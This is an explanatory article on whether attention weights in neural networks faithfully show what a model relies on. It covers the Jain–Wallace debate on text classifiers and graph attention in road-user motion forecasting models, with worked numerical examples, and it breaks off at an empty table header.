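# Attention weights as explanations: do they show what a neural model relies on?

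## What are attention weights, and what would make them an explanation?

Attention weights are numbers that a neural network computes, one for each part of its input, such as each word in a sentence or each car and pedestrian near a junction. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. Each one scales its part's contribution to a weighted average, which the network uses to compute its output. Because the weights look like shares of a whole, people often present them as the reason for a prediction. They colour each word by its weight, or draw a thicker line to the pedestrian with the larger weight, and conclude that the network relied on whatever stands out. Researchers in language processing have argued since 2019 about whether that conclusion is sound. The argument also matters for forecasting the movement of road users, where researchers draw the same kind of picture and often read it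 in the same way.

### How an attention layer works

A layer is one stage of a neural network. It takes in vectors (lists of numbers) and passes new vectors to the next stage. Before an attention layer runs, earlier layers (the encoder) turn each input into a vector. Encoders usually mix in some context, so the vector for a word also carries information about the words around it.

The attention layer gives each encoded input a score. In the terms of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, a query vector $q$ represents whatever the average is for, each input $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, and the score $e_i$ measures how well the key matches the query. Their own rule takes the dot product of the two vectors and divides it by the square root of their length $d$. An older rule, additive attention, feeds both vectors through a small network with learned parameters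 $w$, $W_1$ and $W_2$:

$$e_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad e_i = w^\top \tanh(W_1 k_i + W_2 q)$$

A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each one by their total makes the weights sum to 1. The division also makes each weight relative to the others. One input's weight can rise only if another's falls, and adding the same constant to all the scores leaves the weights unchanged.

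The layer then forms the weighted average $c$, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c)$$

Here $v_i$ is the value vector of input $i$, the transformed representation that the attention weight multiplies. $\theta$ is the output layer's learned parameters, and $\sigma$ converts the result into the form the task needs, such as a probability. In the transformer, which Vaswani's team introduced, a separate learned transformation produces the value vectors. The simpler text classifiers at the centre of the 2019 dispute use the encoded input itself as both key and value.

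Suppose a classifier receives the review "fine but dull" and outputs the probability that the review is favourable. To simplify the arithmetic, each value vector holds a single number, positive for praise and negative for criticism. The scores and values are made up.

| Input | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.245 |
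| but | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −3 | −1.995 |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, so "dull" gets a weight of 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665. The weighted average is −1.75, and the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-c})$ in the output layer turns that into a probability of 0.15.

Real networks compute attention many times. A head is one of several attention computations that run side by side in the same layer, each with its own weights. The translation model of Vaswani and colleagues has eight heads in each of six encoder layers, which makes 48 heads, not counting those in the decoder, the part that writes the translation. Drawing a single attention map therefore requires picking among the heads or averaging over them.

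### From translation to explanation

Attention began as a fix for a problem in neural machine translation. Systems of the time compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector before translating it, and Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this hurt their performance on long sentences. Their model kept one vector for each source word and computed a new weighted average of these vectors before producing each word of the translation.

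Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio interpreted the weights from the start. They described a weight as the probability that a word of the translation comes from a given source word, and said it reflects how important that source word's vector is for the next step. They printed the weights as a grid of grey squares, with English on one side and French on the other, and pointed out that "zone" lined up with "Area" where the model had translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne". Anyone who reads both languages can check such a grid, because there is a right answer to which word translates which.

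Nobody can confirm by reading a film review which words led a model to its verdict. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, print the attention map of a hostile review and remark how tempting it is to conclude that the word "waste" was largely responsible for the model's negative verdict.

It is understandable that people read attention weights as explanations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) points out that older recurrent networks stored information in a hidden state that people could not read, whereas attention weights form an explicit word-to-word map that resembles the way humans read. It adds that researchers rarely stated the assumption behind these maps, that an input with a large weight must matter causally. Researchers also hoped that the transformer would make models more interpretable as a side benefit.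 *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes attention as something the field had looked to for both performance and explanation.

*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) takes a strong version of the view. It treats the weights as directly indicating what is most important to a model, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether this amounts to an explanation. Despite the dispute, people still widely use attention weights to debug and analyse models, according to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026). A textbook, *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), says the weights provide "some interpretability".

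### Forecasting where road users will go

Motion forecasting means predicting where road users will be over the next few seconds. In a self-driving car, the forecasting software takes the positions of everything nearby from the perception system and passes its predictions to the planning system, which chooses what the car does next (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*). The focal agent is the road user whose path the model predicts, and every other road user in the scene is a surrounding agent.

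In what Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, call scenario-based forecasting, the inputs are the past movements of the agents and a detailed map of the lanes. The output is usually a set of possible futures, because the same past can lead to several. For example, a car that slows down before a junction may be about to turn, or its driver may only be cautious. *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2022) uses nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. Its model takes two seconds of past movement and the map, and returns ten paths for the next six seconds, each with a probability. Each path has twelve points, two per second.

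Researchers grade such forecasts by displacement error, the distance between a predicted path and the path that the road user actually took. Let $\hat{p}_t^{(k)}$ be the position that predicted path $k$ gives for time $t$, and $p_t$ the true position. The average displacement error (ADE) of one path, and its minimum over all the paths on offer (minADE), which *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists among the standard metrics, are

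$$\mathrm{ADE}^{(k)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \hat{p}_t^{(k)} - p_t \right\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{minADE} = \min_k \mathrm{ADE}^{(k)}$$

If one path misses by 1, 2 and 3 metres at three successive moments, its ADE is 2 metres. If a second path misses by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres, its ADE is 0.4 metres, and that is the minADE of the pair. (Final displacement error uses only the last point, here 3 metres and 0.6 metres.) Since minADE depends only on the best path, the other paths can change a great deal without affecting it, as long as none becomes the new best.

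A forecasting model has to combine information from a varying number of surrounding agents, and attention is a common way to do it. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues use a graph network, a neural network that represents objects as nodes and recomputes each node's vector from the vectors of the nodes connected to it. Their network has one set of attention weights over individual neighbours and another over relation types, such as pedestrian-to-vehicle. They present the weights as information about the most important agents and interactions in the scene. *GContextFormer* (2025) presents another forecasting model, analyses a scene on a highway ramp, and includes pictures that project the weights back onto the road so that a viewer can see "which neighbor" drove the prediction. Shi and colleagues count lack of interpretability among the field's main challenges and tie it to safety and trust.

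### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on. It is plausible if it looks right to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticize many researchers for conflating the two, and give an example of how they can differ. Suppose a second program, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a fluent paragraph for each of the model's decisions. The paragraph may be very convincing, but nothing guarantees that it has anything to do with the computation behind the decision.

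Another of their hypothetical examples shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. In it, a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it was right. They would therefore make better decisions with the system than without it, even though none of the highlights would accurately show what the model had used.

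A faithful map can also look silly. If a review classifier had learned to count exclamation marks, a faithful map would highlight them.

Whether plausibility or faithfulness matters depends on how someone uses the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case, because it would persuade the judge while misrepresenting how the model reached its prediction.

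They therefore advise that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. The tests should not use correct answers supplied by humans either, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes, and such answers bring in ideas about what the model should have done. They also expect that no method will ever be perfectly faithful, and ask for faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree. A method could be faithful enough for one task or kind of input but not for another.

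### What an attention map of a traffic scene could mean

As a car approaches a crossing, an attention map might show a thick line from the car to a pedestrian on the kerb. A viewer could take that line as the answer to any of three questions.

Whether the forecast depended on the pedestrian is a question about the model alone, so what the car actually did next is irrelevant. One can test this dependence by input removal, which means deleting the pedestrian, rerunning the whole model and comparing the two forecasts.

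Determining whether the pedestrian made the forecast more accurate requires knowing the true path. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) investigate this for each surrounding agent using Shapley values, which give an agent's average effect over all the orders in which the agents could be added. They measure the effect on a score that compares the forecast with the true path, so an agent can be helpful or harmful.

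*Did the pedestrian influence the real driver?* This question doesn't involve the model. Driving datasets do not record a driver's reasons, so researchers rely on human judgement. Jost and colleagues draw on earlier work in which people labelled agents by hand as causal or non-causal. They describe this procedure as subjective and too laborious for large datasets.

The answers can differ within a single scene. Suppose the model forecasts that the car will stop if the pedestrian is in the input and drive on if not. The pedestrian was actually just waiting for a bus, and the driver ignored them and drove on. The forecast depended on the pedestrian, but including the pedestrian made it worse, and the pedestrian had no effect on the driver. A thick line to the pedestrian would be faithful to the model, though anyone who had watched the scene would call it wrong.

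Faithfulness, then, concerns only what the model's output depends on, but some authors shift from that question to whether an explanation is plausible. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues set out to show which interactions matter most to the forecast, then note that the influences they found are what one would expect from a human driver. That agreement makes the explanation plausible, but it would be evidence of faithfulness only if we already knew that the model forecasts in the way that people drive.

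### The two conditions that opened the dispute

Jain and Wallace proposed two properties that attention weights should have if they are to be faithful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), replying the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, call weights with these properties consistent and exclusive.

Weights are consistent if they agree with other measures of how important each input is. Jain and Wallace use two such measures. One is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. The other is leave-one-out, which means deleting one word, rerunning the model and recording how far the output moves. The review "fine but dull" passes the leave-one-out check. Without "dull" the probability of a favourable review jumps from 0.15 to 0.68; without "fine" it drops to 0.07, and without "but" to 0.13. That puts the three words in the same order as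 their attention weights. (The example assumes that deleting a word leaves the scores and values of the others as they were, so that the softmax merely shares out the weight afresh.)

Weights are exclusive if a substantially different set of weights would have given a different prediction. The idea is that a map with "dull" in the brightest colour is hard to defend as the reason for an output if a map with "fine" brightest goes with the same output. In the toy example, swapping the weights of "fine" and "dull" moves the average to −0.07 and the probability to 0.48, so the prediction depends on how the weights are assigned.

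One can dispute both conditions before running any experiment. A consistency test is only as good as the measures it compares the weights with, and Jain and Wallace do not claim that gradients or leave-one-out scores are ground truth. They also admit that how closely the weights should agree with those measures is subjective. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that exclusivity doesn't matter to someone who wants only a plausible explanation, because a second account of a prediction does not make the first one false, and the right test of plausibility is to ask people. An engineer who needs to know what a forecast relied on cannot find out by asking people, and has to study how the weights of a trained model behave.

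## How does attention over objects and over relation types work?

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues adapted their forecasting model, XHGP (Explainable Heterogeneous Graph-based Policy), from PGP, which Deo, Wolff and Beijbom (2021) introduced in *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction Conditioned on Lane-Graph Traversals*. PGP's only nodes are stretches of lane, and it mixes each surrounding agent into the vectors of nearby lanes, so no weight links one car to another. XHGP gives every road user its own node without losing accuracy, with a minADE over ten paths of 0.94 metres, against 0.95 when the team reproduced PGP. The team calls XHGP's weights over individual neighbours "object-level attention" and its weights over relation types "type-level attention".

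### The scene as a graph

XHGP uses a heterogeneous graph, a network with several types of nodes and connections. Its nodes are lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. A lane node represents 20 metres of a lane's centre line as a sequence of points, each with a position, a direction and yes-or-no flags for stop lines, turn stops, crosswalks and traffic lights. A vehicle or pedestrian node starts from the agent's recent positions, speeds, accelerations and turning rates. The graph covers the area up to 80 metres ahead of the focal agent, 20 metres behind it and 50 metres to the side, and has up to 100 nodes.

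Five relation types connect them:

| Relation type | Information flows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Successor | lane to lane | one segment follows the other along a lane |
| Proximal | lane to lane | segments lie close together and point in similar directions |
| Vehicle-to-lane | vehicle to lane | within 10 metres; the focal agent connects to every lane in the area |
| Vehicle-to-vehicle | vehicle to vehicle | less than 20 metres apart |
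| Pedestrian-to-vehicle | pedestrian to vehicle | less than 20 metres apart |

Some connections are missing from this list, which limits what the weights can show. No relation runs from a lane to a vehicle, so the focal agent's attention weights never include the road layout, however much the forecast depends on it. A pedestrian 25 metres away also has no direct connection to the focal agent, so an attention map shows no line between them.

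Before applying attention, XHGP encodes each object as a vector of 32 numbers using gated recurrent units, small networks that process a sequence one step at a time. One network encodes the focal agent, another encodes surrounding agents of both kinds, and a third encodes lanes. Each network processes objects separately, so in the first attention layer a weight on a pedestrian applies to that pedestrian alone, unlike a weight on a word in a typical text classifier.

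### Weights over individual neighbours

Let $z_i$ be the encoding of the node that the layer is updating, such as the focal agent, and $z_j$ the encoding of a neighbour. In slightly simplified notation, XHGP's object-level score and weight are

$$e_{ij} = a^\top\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big([W z_i \,\|\, W z_j]\big), \qquad \alpha_{ij}^{r} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N_r(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $a$ are learned, and $\|$ joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones. The set $N_r(i)$ contains only the neighbours that relation type $r$ connects to node $i$. The sum in the denominator runs over that set, so vehicles compete with vehicles for weight, and pedestrians with pedestrians. The layer then averages each group into one summary vector:

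$$h_i^{r} = \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} \alpha_{ij}^{r}\, W z_j$$

One would expect the weights to depend on the focal agent. A car doing 50 kilometres an hour has more reason to slow for a pedestrian than a parked one does. As printed, though, the equation doesn't allow this. LeakyReLU acts on each number separately, so if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two halves of $a$, the score splits into two parts:

$$e_{ij} = a_1^\top\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(W z_i) + a_2^\top\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(W z_j)$$

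The first part is the same for every neighbour $j$, and adding a constant to all the scores leaves a softmax unchanged. The focal agent's encoding therefore cancels out of the weights.

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, found a similar fault in the standard graph attention layer. They proved that it ranks neighbours in the same order whichever node is receiving the information, which they called static attention. To show that this matters, they built a lookup task in which each node had to fetch a number from the one neighbour with a matching letter. A standard layer with one head could not fit even the training data. Their repaired layer solved the task perfectly with up to 100 letters.

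The repaired layer multiplies by $a$ after the LeakyReLU instead of before it, and applies $W$ to the joined vector instead of to each half. XHGP's equation includes only the first change. XHGP's code may still use the repaired layer, since common graph libraries include it. Even if the code follows the equation, the weights may depend on distance. Deo and colleagues measure all positions from the focal agent, and if XHGP keeps that convention, a neighbour's own encoding already contains its distance. The focal agent's speed would still have no effect on the first layer's object weights.

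### Weights over relation types

The second step comes from Yang, Guan and colleagues (2020), whose *Interpretable and Efficient Heterogeneous Graph Convolutional Network* deals with networks such as a bibliography of papers, authors, conferences and terms. They reasoned that the conference that published a paper may be more useful for judging its quality than its other neighbours, so the model should learn how much weight to give each type. Within a type they used fixed weights from the graph, partly because an author's papers contribute equally to the author's expertise and partly to save computation. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues replaced those fixed weights with the learned object weights above. *Virtual Nodes based Heterogeneous Graph Convolutional Neural Network for Efficient Long-Range Information Aggregation* (2025) still uses the original arrangement of fixed weights within types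 and attention between them.

At this level the inputs are the summary vectors $h_i^r$, one for each relation type, plus the node's own vector $h_i$. The scores are

$$s_i^{r} = \mathrm{ELU}\big([h_i^{r} W_k \,\|\, h_i W_q]\cdot w\big), \qquad s_i^{\text{self}} = \mathrm{ELU}\big([h_i W_k \,\|\, h_i W_q]\cdot w\big)$$

Here $W_k$ and $W_q$ are learned matrices that produce keys and queries, and $w$ is a learned vector that turns each joined pair into one number. Vehicles have one set of these parameters and lanes another. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and squeezes negative ones into the range between −1 and 0. A softmax over all the scores, including the node's own, gives type weights $\beta_i^{\text{self}}$ and $\beta_i^{r}$ that sum to 1. The node's new vector is

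$$\hat{h}_i = \mathrm{ELU}\Big(\beta_i^{\text{self}}\, h_i + \sum_r \beta_i^{r}\, h_i^{r}\Big)$$

(The paper's text calls this step scaled dot-product attention, but the formulas it prints are of the additive kind.)

The query can change the size of the gap between vehicles and pedestrians, but not which ranks higher, because it adds the same amount to every score before the ELU, and a larger input to the ELU always gives a larger output. The ranking differs from one car to the next mainly because each car has different neighbours and therefore different summaries. The query thus plays a smaller role than Yang and colleagues suggest when they treat it as essential for giving each object its own type weights.

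The ELU also keeps type weights away from zero, because no score can fall below −1. If two groups score 0, the third gets a weight of at least 0.16, even if its contents don't help the forecast. Its weight can drop further only if another group's score rises.

### A worked example

Suppose the focal agent has two vehicles, A and B, and one pedestrian within 20 metres. The object-level softmax gives A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3. The pedestrian is alone in its group, so it gets 1.0 whatever its score, because any number divided by itself is 1. It could be stepping into the road or walking away from it. The type weights are 0.5 for the focal agent itself, 0.3 for vehicles and 0.2 for pedestrians. (All these numbers are made up.)

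Substituting the summary vectors into the last equation shows how much weight each object receives overall:

$$\hat{h}_i = \mathrm{ELU}\Big(\beta_i^{\text{self}}\, h_i + \sum_r \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} \beta_i^{r}\,\alpha_{ij}^{r}\, W z_j\Big)$$

The number that multiplies a neighbour's value vector $W z_j$ is the product of its object weight and its type weight.

| Input | Object weight | Type weight | Product | Mean of the two |
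|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal agent itself | none | 0.5 | 0.50 | none |
| Vehicle A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Vehicle B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Pedestrian | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The products add up to 1. The last column is there because Carrasco Limeros and colleagues write that they aggregate both attention scores for their pictures but don't give a formula. Their expanded 2023 journal version doesn't give one either. The product is the best-supported reading of "aggregate", since it follows from the model's equations and Yang's team also multiplies weights to score a connection. Vehicle A gets the thickest line to the focal agent with products, but the pedestrian gets it with means or with object weights alone.

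If we add a second pedestrian with the same encoding as the first (two people walking side by side would come close), their scores are equal, so each gets an object weight of 0.5. The average of two identical vectors is the same vector, so the pedestrian summary $h_i^r$ doesn't change. The type score depends on this summary, so it doesn't change either, and the type weight stays at 0.2. The product of the object weight and the type weight is now 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for each pedestrian.

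So the line to the first pedestrian is half as thick as before, although the pedestrians' combined input to the focal agent hasn't changed. A viewer comparing the two maps might conclude that the model relied less on pedestrians in the second. Adding up the line thicknesses within each group would avoid that mistake, since the total is 0.20 in both cases. A limit of the design is that ten identical pedestrians have the same effect on the focal agent's vector as one, because XHGP averages within each group.

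### What the weights leave out

XHGP applies the procedure twice, and the second layer takes the first layer's output as its input. Each vehicle's vector can therefore already include information from its neighbours when it enters the second layer. Suppose that the pedestrian in the original example stands within 20 metres of all three vehicles, and that every vehicle has the same type weights in both layers. After the first layer, 0.2 of each vehicle's vector comes from the pedestrian. In the second layer, the focal agent's vector draws 0.2 directly from the pedestrian and 0.8 from the three vehicles, itself included, which contribute another 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 from the pedestrian. The pedestrian's total share is 0.36, but a map of the second layer's weights would show 0.20.

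Yang and colleagues score longer connections in their model by multiplying the weights along each path through the layers and adding the products. This calculation leaves out the ELU and what the matrices do to the vectors. It does show that a line to vehicle A can partly represent people near vehicle A. A pedestrian too far away to have its own line to the focal agent can still affect the agent this way.

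A bigger omission comes after the second layer. XHGP joins the focal agent's final vector $\hat{h}_0$ to $z_0$, the encoding of the agent's past movement, and passes the pair $[\hat{h}_0 \,\|\, z_0]$ to the decoder, which produces the paths. This means $z_0$ reaches the decoder without going through attention. In the example, the focal agent's weight of 0.50 describes only its share of $\hat{h}_0$. If that weight were close to zero, the decoder would still receive the agent's full encoding. Similarly, the surrounding agents could have large shares of $\hat{h}_0$ even if the forecast depended almost entirely on $z_0$.

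Earlier models added a layer's input back to its output (a residual connection) and placed the outputs of several heads side by side. Yang's team had made a related criticism of these models, arguing that either step makes it hard to assess what each part contributes, because the weights no longer divide up the whole result. XHGP's layers avoid this problem, but its direct path brings it back.

The decoder follows PGP and has its own weights. Deo and colleagues describe how it first gives each connection between lane segments a probability, based on the focal agent's motion and the vectors of the two segments. It then samples likely routes through the lanes. For each route, another attention layer averages the vectors of the lane segments along it, using a query from the focal agent's motion. A final network combines this average, the motion encoding and a random vector to produce a path.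 The random vector lets the model predict different speeds along the same route. After many samples, the model clusters the paths and returns ten.

In XHGP, the lane vectors also carry information about road users. A pedestrian affects a nearby vehicle's vector in the first layer, and that vector affects the vectors of surrounding lanes in the second. Information about the pedestrian can therefore change which route the decoder prefers without passing through the focal agent's final vector. A map of the attention lines into the focal agent doesn't show this influence.

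The training that Deo's team describes does not push the attention weights towards being good explanations. One part of the training objective rewards the model for giving high probability to the route the driver took, and the other rewards it for predicting one path close to the true one. In the journal version, Carrasco Limeros and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace and accept that attention is a proxy for explainability rather than a direct indicator of it. They add that attention in a graph of a road scene can still capture real interactions between agents and the road. Tests on the trained model would have to show how well XHGP's weights do this.

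### One network for every relation

In *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention*, Demmler, Tamke and colleagues (2024) wanted to make it easier to follow information through a forecasting model. Their model handles lanes and agents in a single attention network with no separate type-level step, whereas earlier designs passed information through a series of separate modules.

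This network gives each agent one node for every moment of its observed past, called a trajectory-step node, and one full-trajectory node that collects them. Trajectory-step nodes exchange information with up to five lane nodes within 7 metres, and with the five nearest agents within 100 metres at the same moment. Unlike XHGP, this network has weights from lanes to agents, and it connects nodes over much longer distances. It applies the cap of five before computing attention, so in a crowd the sixth-nearest pedestrian gets no weight.

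For a neighbour $j$ with relation type $r$ to node $i$, and leaving out the index for heads, the equations are

$$f_{jri} = \big[W_{s,r} v_i \,\|\, W_{n,r} v_j \,\|\, W_{e,r} e_{jri}\big], \qquad \alpha_{jri} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(a^\top \sigma(f_{jri})\big)$$

$$v_i' = \sigma\Big(W_{\text{res}}\, v_i + \sum_{(j,r)\in N(i)} \alpha_{jri}\,\big(W_{n,r} v_j + W_{e,r} e_{jri}\big)\Big)$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the nodes' vectors, $e_{jri}$ describes the connection between them, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and the matrices $W$ and the vector $a$ are learned. The matrices within $f$ differ by relation type, but all types share the same $a$.

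The softmax has the subscript $i$, for the receiving node, and the sum in the second equation runs over every neighbour and every relation type of that node. The most natural reading is that all the incoming connections share a single softmax, so a larger weight on a lane leaves less for a car or a pedestrian. But the equations do not rule out a separate softmax for each relation type, in which case the weights into a node would add up to the number of types present instead of 1.

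A simplified version of the earlier example, without lanes or separate moments, shows how much this matters. The exponentials of the scores are 7 for vehicle A, 3 for vehicle B and 3 for each pedestrian. With a single softmax, one pedestrian gets a weight of 3/13, while two identical pedestrians get 3/16 each.

| | XHGP, one pedestrian | XHGP, two pedestrians | Single softmax, one pedestrian | Single softmax, two pedestrians |
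|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Vehicle B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Each pedestrian | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Pedestrians together | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

In XHGP, adding the second pedestrian only changes how the pedestrians' share is divided between them. In a single softmax, it also raises their joint share and takes weight from both vehicles, which changes the receiving node's vector. The same drop in one pedestrian's weight can therefore come with no change in the pedestrians' combined input or with a large increase. The table has no row for the focal agent because its own vector enters this network through a separate term, $W_{\text{res}} v_i$, outside the softmax.

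Demmler and colleagues chose their scoring rule to prevent the static attention that Brody's team had identified. But their printed formula, like XHGP's, transforms the two nodes separately and joins the results before the nonlinearity, so the receiving node's vector again cancels among neighbours of one relation type. Any information about how two particular agents relate to each other must then come from the connection's own features, $e_{jri}$. The vector does not cancel between relation types, because $W_{s,r}$ differs by type. With a single softmax, the receiving node can therefore still affect how much weight pedestrians get relative to lanes.

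The unified network also has residual connections and several parallel heads, the two features that Yang's team warned about. It applies four layers to the lanes alone and four more to the whole scene, then merges the result with features of the agent's trajectory that bypassed the graph, much as XHGP does with $z_0$. An optional refinement stage uses further attention layers to compare each predicted path with nearby lanes and correct it. By that point a single pedestrian has a separate weight for each observed moment, head and layer in which it has a connection, and Demmler and colleagues give no rule for reducing these weights to the one line that a viewer sees.

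## Do the inputs with the largest weights matter most to the prediction?

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights agree with another measure of importance by ranking the words of each text by both. With the recurrent encoders that were common at the time, the two rankings agreed only weakly. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, published the same year, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights inside trained models and checked whether the decision changed. The input with the largest weight usually mattered more than a random one, but in most documents removing either made no difference to the decision. Both results depend on how one measures importance, and much of the later debate has been about how to measure it.

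### Comparing attention with other measures

Seven of Jain and Wallace's datasets are for binary classification. They include single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, SST), whole film reviews (IMDB), posts about hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups), and hospital discharge summaries of patients with acute or chronic anemia. Other datasets are for answering questions about a passage or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

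Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards, so the vector for each word can carry information from the whole text. For comparison, they also trained models with a much simpler encoder that transforms each word separately. They call it the average encoder because the attention-weighted average is the only step in these models that combines words.

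They compared the attention weights with leave-one-out scores and with gradients. When computing the gradients, they held the attention weights fixed, so a gradient shows how the output responds to a word if the weights stay as they are. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau. If $C$ is the number of pairs of words that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders, then without ties

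$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A tau of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. In "fine but dull", attention and leave-one-out put all three pairs of words in the same order, so tau is 1. A tau of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a tau of 0.1 means they agree on 55%, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, average encoder |
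|---|---|---|---|
| SST sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

(These are average values of tau between attention and the other measure. A range covers the two classes.)

The correlation was statistically significant for nearly every IMDB review but for fewer than 60% of SST sentences, although the average correlation was about the same in both datasets. The difference in significance mostly reflects text length. IMDB reviews average 179 words and SST sentences 19, and a weak correlation is easier to distinguish from zero when there are more words.

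The difference between the encoders matters more. With the average encoder, a weight at the position of "waste" applies only to that word. The recurrent encoder produces a vector at that position that may contain information about any word in the review, and the weight multiplies this vector, while the gradient and leave-one-out scores still refer to the original words. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mismatch was why the weights and scores disagreed. If they were right, the weights could be a good guide to which vectors matter, but a map that displays them over words would still be misleading.

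Part of the difference comes from arithmetic, though. With the average encoder and fixed weights, the gradient for word $i$, whose input vector is $x_i$, is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_i} = \sigma'(\theta \cdot c)\;\alpha_i\;\theta^\top \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x_i}$$

The attention weight $\alpha_i$ is one of the factors, so the gradient ranking leans towards the attention ranking from the start. Something similar holds for leave-one-out. If deleting word $i$ leaves the scores and values of the other words alone, the weighted average moves by

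$$c_{-i} - c = \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_i}\,(c - v_i)$$

which also grows with the weight. Jain and Wallace found that agreement with leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher on average for the simple encoder. One should expect high figures there, and they do show that weights can track influence when each value vector belongs to one word. They are less useful as a standard that a recurrent model ought to have met.

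Kendall's tau also has a weakness, because it counts every pair of words equally. Suppose a text has 100 words, of which five matter. Attention ranks those five at the top in the right order and the other 95 at random. Of the 4,950 pairs, 4,465 involve two words that don't matter, and on those the rankings agree only half the time. Tau is then about 0.1, roughly the figure for 20 Newsgroups, even though a map of the five largest weights would show exactly the words that matter, in the right order.

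Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words could lower their figures, but gave two reasons to doubt that this explained everything. The first is that the same noise should have lowered the figures for the average encoder, which were high. This reason is weak, because with that encoder the weight is a factor in both the gradient and leave-one-out measures, even for irrelevant words. The second is that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, except on the sentence-pair task, where leave-one-out agreed better with attention than with gradients. This is better evidence, although both measures estimate what happens when a word changes, so they could agree even about words that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention picks out the right top few words.

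They also noticed that agreement was better where a few words determine the answer, as when a discharge summary shows that a patient has diabetes.

### Erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith excluded the encoder and tested whether the weights at least identify which vectors matter to the layers after attention. In their method, called weight erasure, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran only the final classification layer. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

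Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews on scales of five or ten classes. Some models had a single attention layer over all the words. Others had one attention layer over the words of each sentence and a second over the sentences. In these, Serrano and Smith erased only sentence weights. They combined each design with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that mixes each input with at most two neighbours on either side, and with no encoder, for a total of 24 models across the four datasets.

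In one experiment, researchers erased the largest attention weight in each document and, separately, one chosen at random. Erasing the largest usually changed the output probabilities more. When it didn't, the two weights tended to be nearly equal, as we would expect if larger weights matter more. But even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two effects were often almost the same size.

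Changes in the decision itself were rare. For the models with recurrent encoders and attention over sentences, the percentages of test documents were:

| Dataset | Only erasing the top sentence changed the decision | Erasing the random sentence changed it, whether or not the top one did | Neither changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
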